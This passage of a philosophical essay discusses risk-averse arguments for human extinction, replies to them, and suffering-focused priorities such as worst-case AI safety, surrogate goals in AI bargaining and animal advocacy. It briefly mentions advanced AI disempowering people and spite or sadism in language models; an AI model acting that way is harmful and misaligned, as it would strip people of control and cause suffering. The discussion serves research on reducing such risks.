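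Andreas Mogensen argues in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that there is no known way of combining people's interests that both respects their attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when choices affect who will exist.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that even someone as cautious as Pettigrew's donor has better ways to avoid a miserable future than ending humanity. Making a miserable future less likely and a mediocre one more likely is better than making extinction more likely by the same amount. The donor could work against permanent dictatorship, war or factory farming, which would also help beings alive now.

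Pettigrew's own figures make this reply stronger than it first appears. The Quiet End Foundation raises the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and lowers the other probabilities in proportion. The probability of a miserable future is only 1 in 10 million, so it falls by about 1 in a trillion. A project that directly reduced that probability by 2 in a trillion would do more good without making the better futures less likely.

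Pettigrew also assumes that the end would be peaceful. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, accepts that his movement will fail because it would need everyone to stop having children, even by accident. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh expect that any realistic method would be violent, such as building weapons for a future war or rushing towards dangerous AI. These methods would also make long-term misery more likely. War makes it harder for countries to cooperate, and an advanced AI might disempower people without killing them. On Pettigrew's figures, a plan to cause extinction that raised the risk of misery by even a few trillionths would defeat its own purpose.

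They find one way in which Pettigrew's approach does weaken the usual case for survival. In their example, a civilization on another planet will share the fate of ours, with a 70 per cent chance of utopia, worth 100, and a 30 per cent chance of dystopia, worth −100. With R(x) = x<sup>2</sup>, the gamble scores 100 × 0.49 − 100 × 0.51 = −2, so a cautious person would prefer an empty planet, which scores zero. Humanity can die out now and do nothing about the other planet. Or it can wait for a technology that would let it prevent the other civilization from existing, and then die out. That technology is as likely to be possible as not.

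Dying out now scores −2. If humanity waits, there is a 35 per cent chance that the other planet becomes a utopia, a 50 per cent chance that both planets end up empty, and a 15 per cent chance that the other planet becomes a dystopia. Waiting therefore scores 100 × 0.35<sup>2</sup> − 100 × (1 − 0.85<sup>2</sup>) = 12.25 − 27.75 = −15.5. The cautious person should choose extinction now, even though all that waiting could do is give humanity the power to prevent a gamble she thinks unacceptable. Someone trying to minimize expected suffering would wait, because waiting would halve the chance of a dystopia on the other planet. So two people who both want extinction, one out of caution about risk and the other out of concern for suffering, may make opposite choices about when it should happen.

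### What suffering reducers recommend instead

Gloor favours what he and others call worst-case AI safety, which prioritises the methods least likely to fail in the worst ways. Like Yudkowsky, he would not begin with an AI that fully represented human values. An early AI with limited effects could help keep the world stable and prevent an arms race. He expects many alignment researchers to prefer such caution anyway, so the approach also meets his standard of cooperation.

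Other researchers concentrate on conflict between AI systems. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, bargaining could fail if two AIs had different but reasonable ideas of what was fair, and each refused to accept less. Researchers study bargaining procedures that both would have reason to adopt, and ways for AIs to reveal enough about themselves to be trusted. They also study surrogate goals, which would make an AI care about something harmless, such as a worthless token, as much as the things it really protects. A blackmailer might then threaten to destroy the token instead, and nobody would suffer if the threat were carried out. This works only if the AI gives in no more readily than before, and if its rivals believe that it cares about the token.

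AI companies could reduce the same dangers without solving these technical problems. The Center suggests that they coordinate safety standards, protect their systems from hackers, and set up internal checks so that no single person can control a powerful AI. Companies racing to be first have little reason to guard against unlikely disasters, because these precautions don't make their products better at ordinary tasks.

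A broader approach is to persuade people to care more about suffering, including that of animals and digital minds. If the people with the most power in the long run cared enough about preventing severe suffering, there would be no s-risks. But advocating one set of values may provoke others to campaign for the opposite values. Successful advocacy might also lead settlers to create more of the animals people had learned to value. The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends presenting arguments that open-minded people with other values would welcome. It also warns against encouraging people to pursue whatever they calculate will reduce suffering most, because their calculations may be badly wrong. Political reforms that make compromise easier could also help, since they would give some influence to a minority who care about animals.

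The main question for animal advocates is whether to spend money on today's farms or on the far future. In 2025, Lizka and Ben West recommended that most advocates continue their current work but favour projects that produce results quickly. A company's promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens may not matter once AI has transformed the economy. One estimate of the value of such promises in Poland assumed they would stay relevant for a median of 37 years, or 9 years after adjusting for AI. If every year counts the same, the adjustment makes the promises worth roughly a quarter as much, and projects that take a decade to produce results may be worth almost nothing.

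They reject the reply that a tiny chance of influencing the far future must be worth more because so many animals might live then. Without a specific reason to expect a project to help in a transformed world, they think it could just as easily do harm, so they count its long-term value as roughly zero. Regan's followers have a simpler reason to close farms now, which is that farming wrongs the animals in them whatever happens later. People who doubt that anyone can predict the far future may also conclude that farms should close now.

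Organizations in this field divide the work similarly. The Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cooperative AI Foundation prioritize technical research on conflict between AI systems, and the Center also studies spite and sadism in language models. The Center for Reducing Suffering develops suffering-focused ethics and examines political reforms that might encourage compromise. Wild Animal Initiative and Anima International focus on animals.
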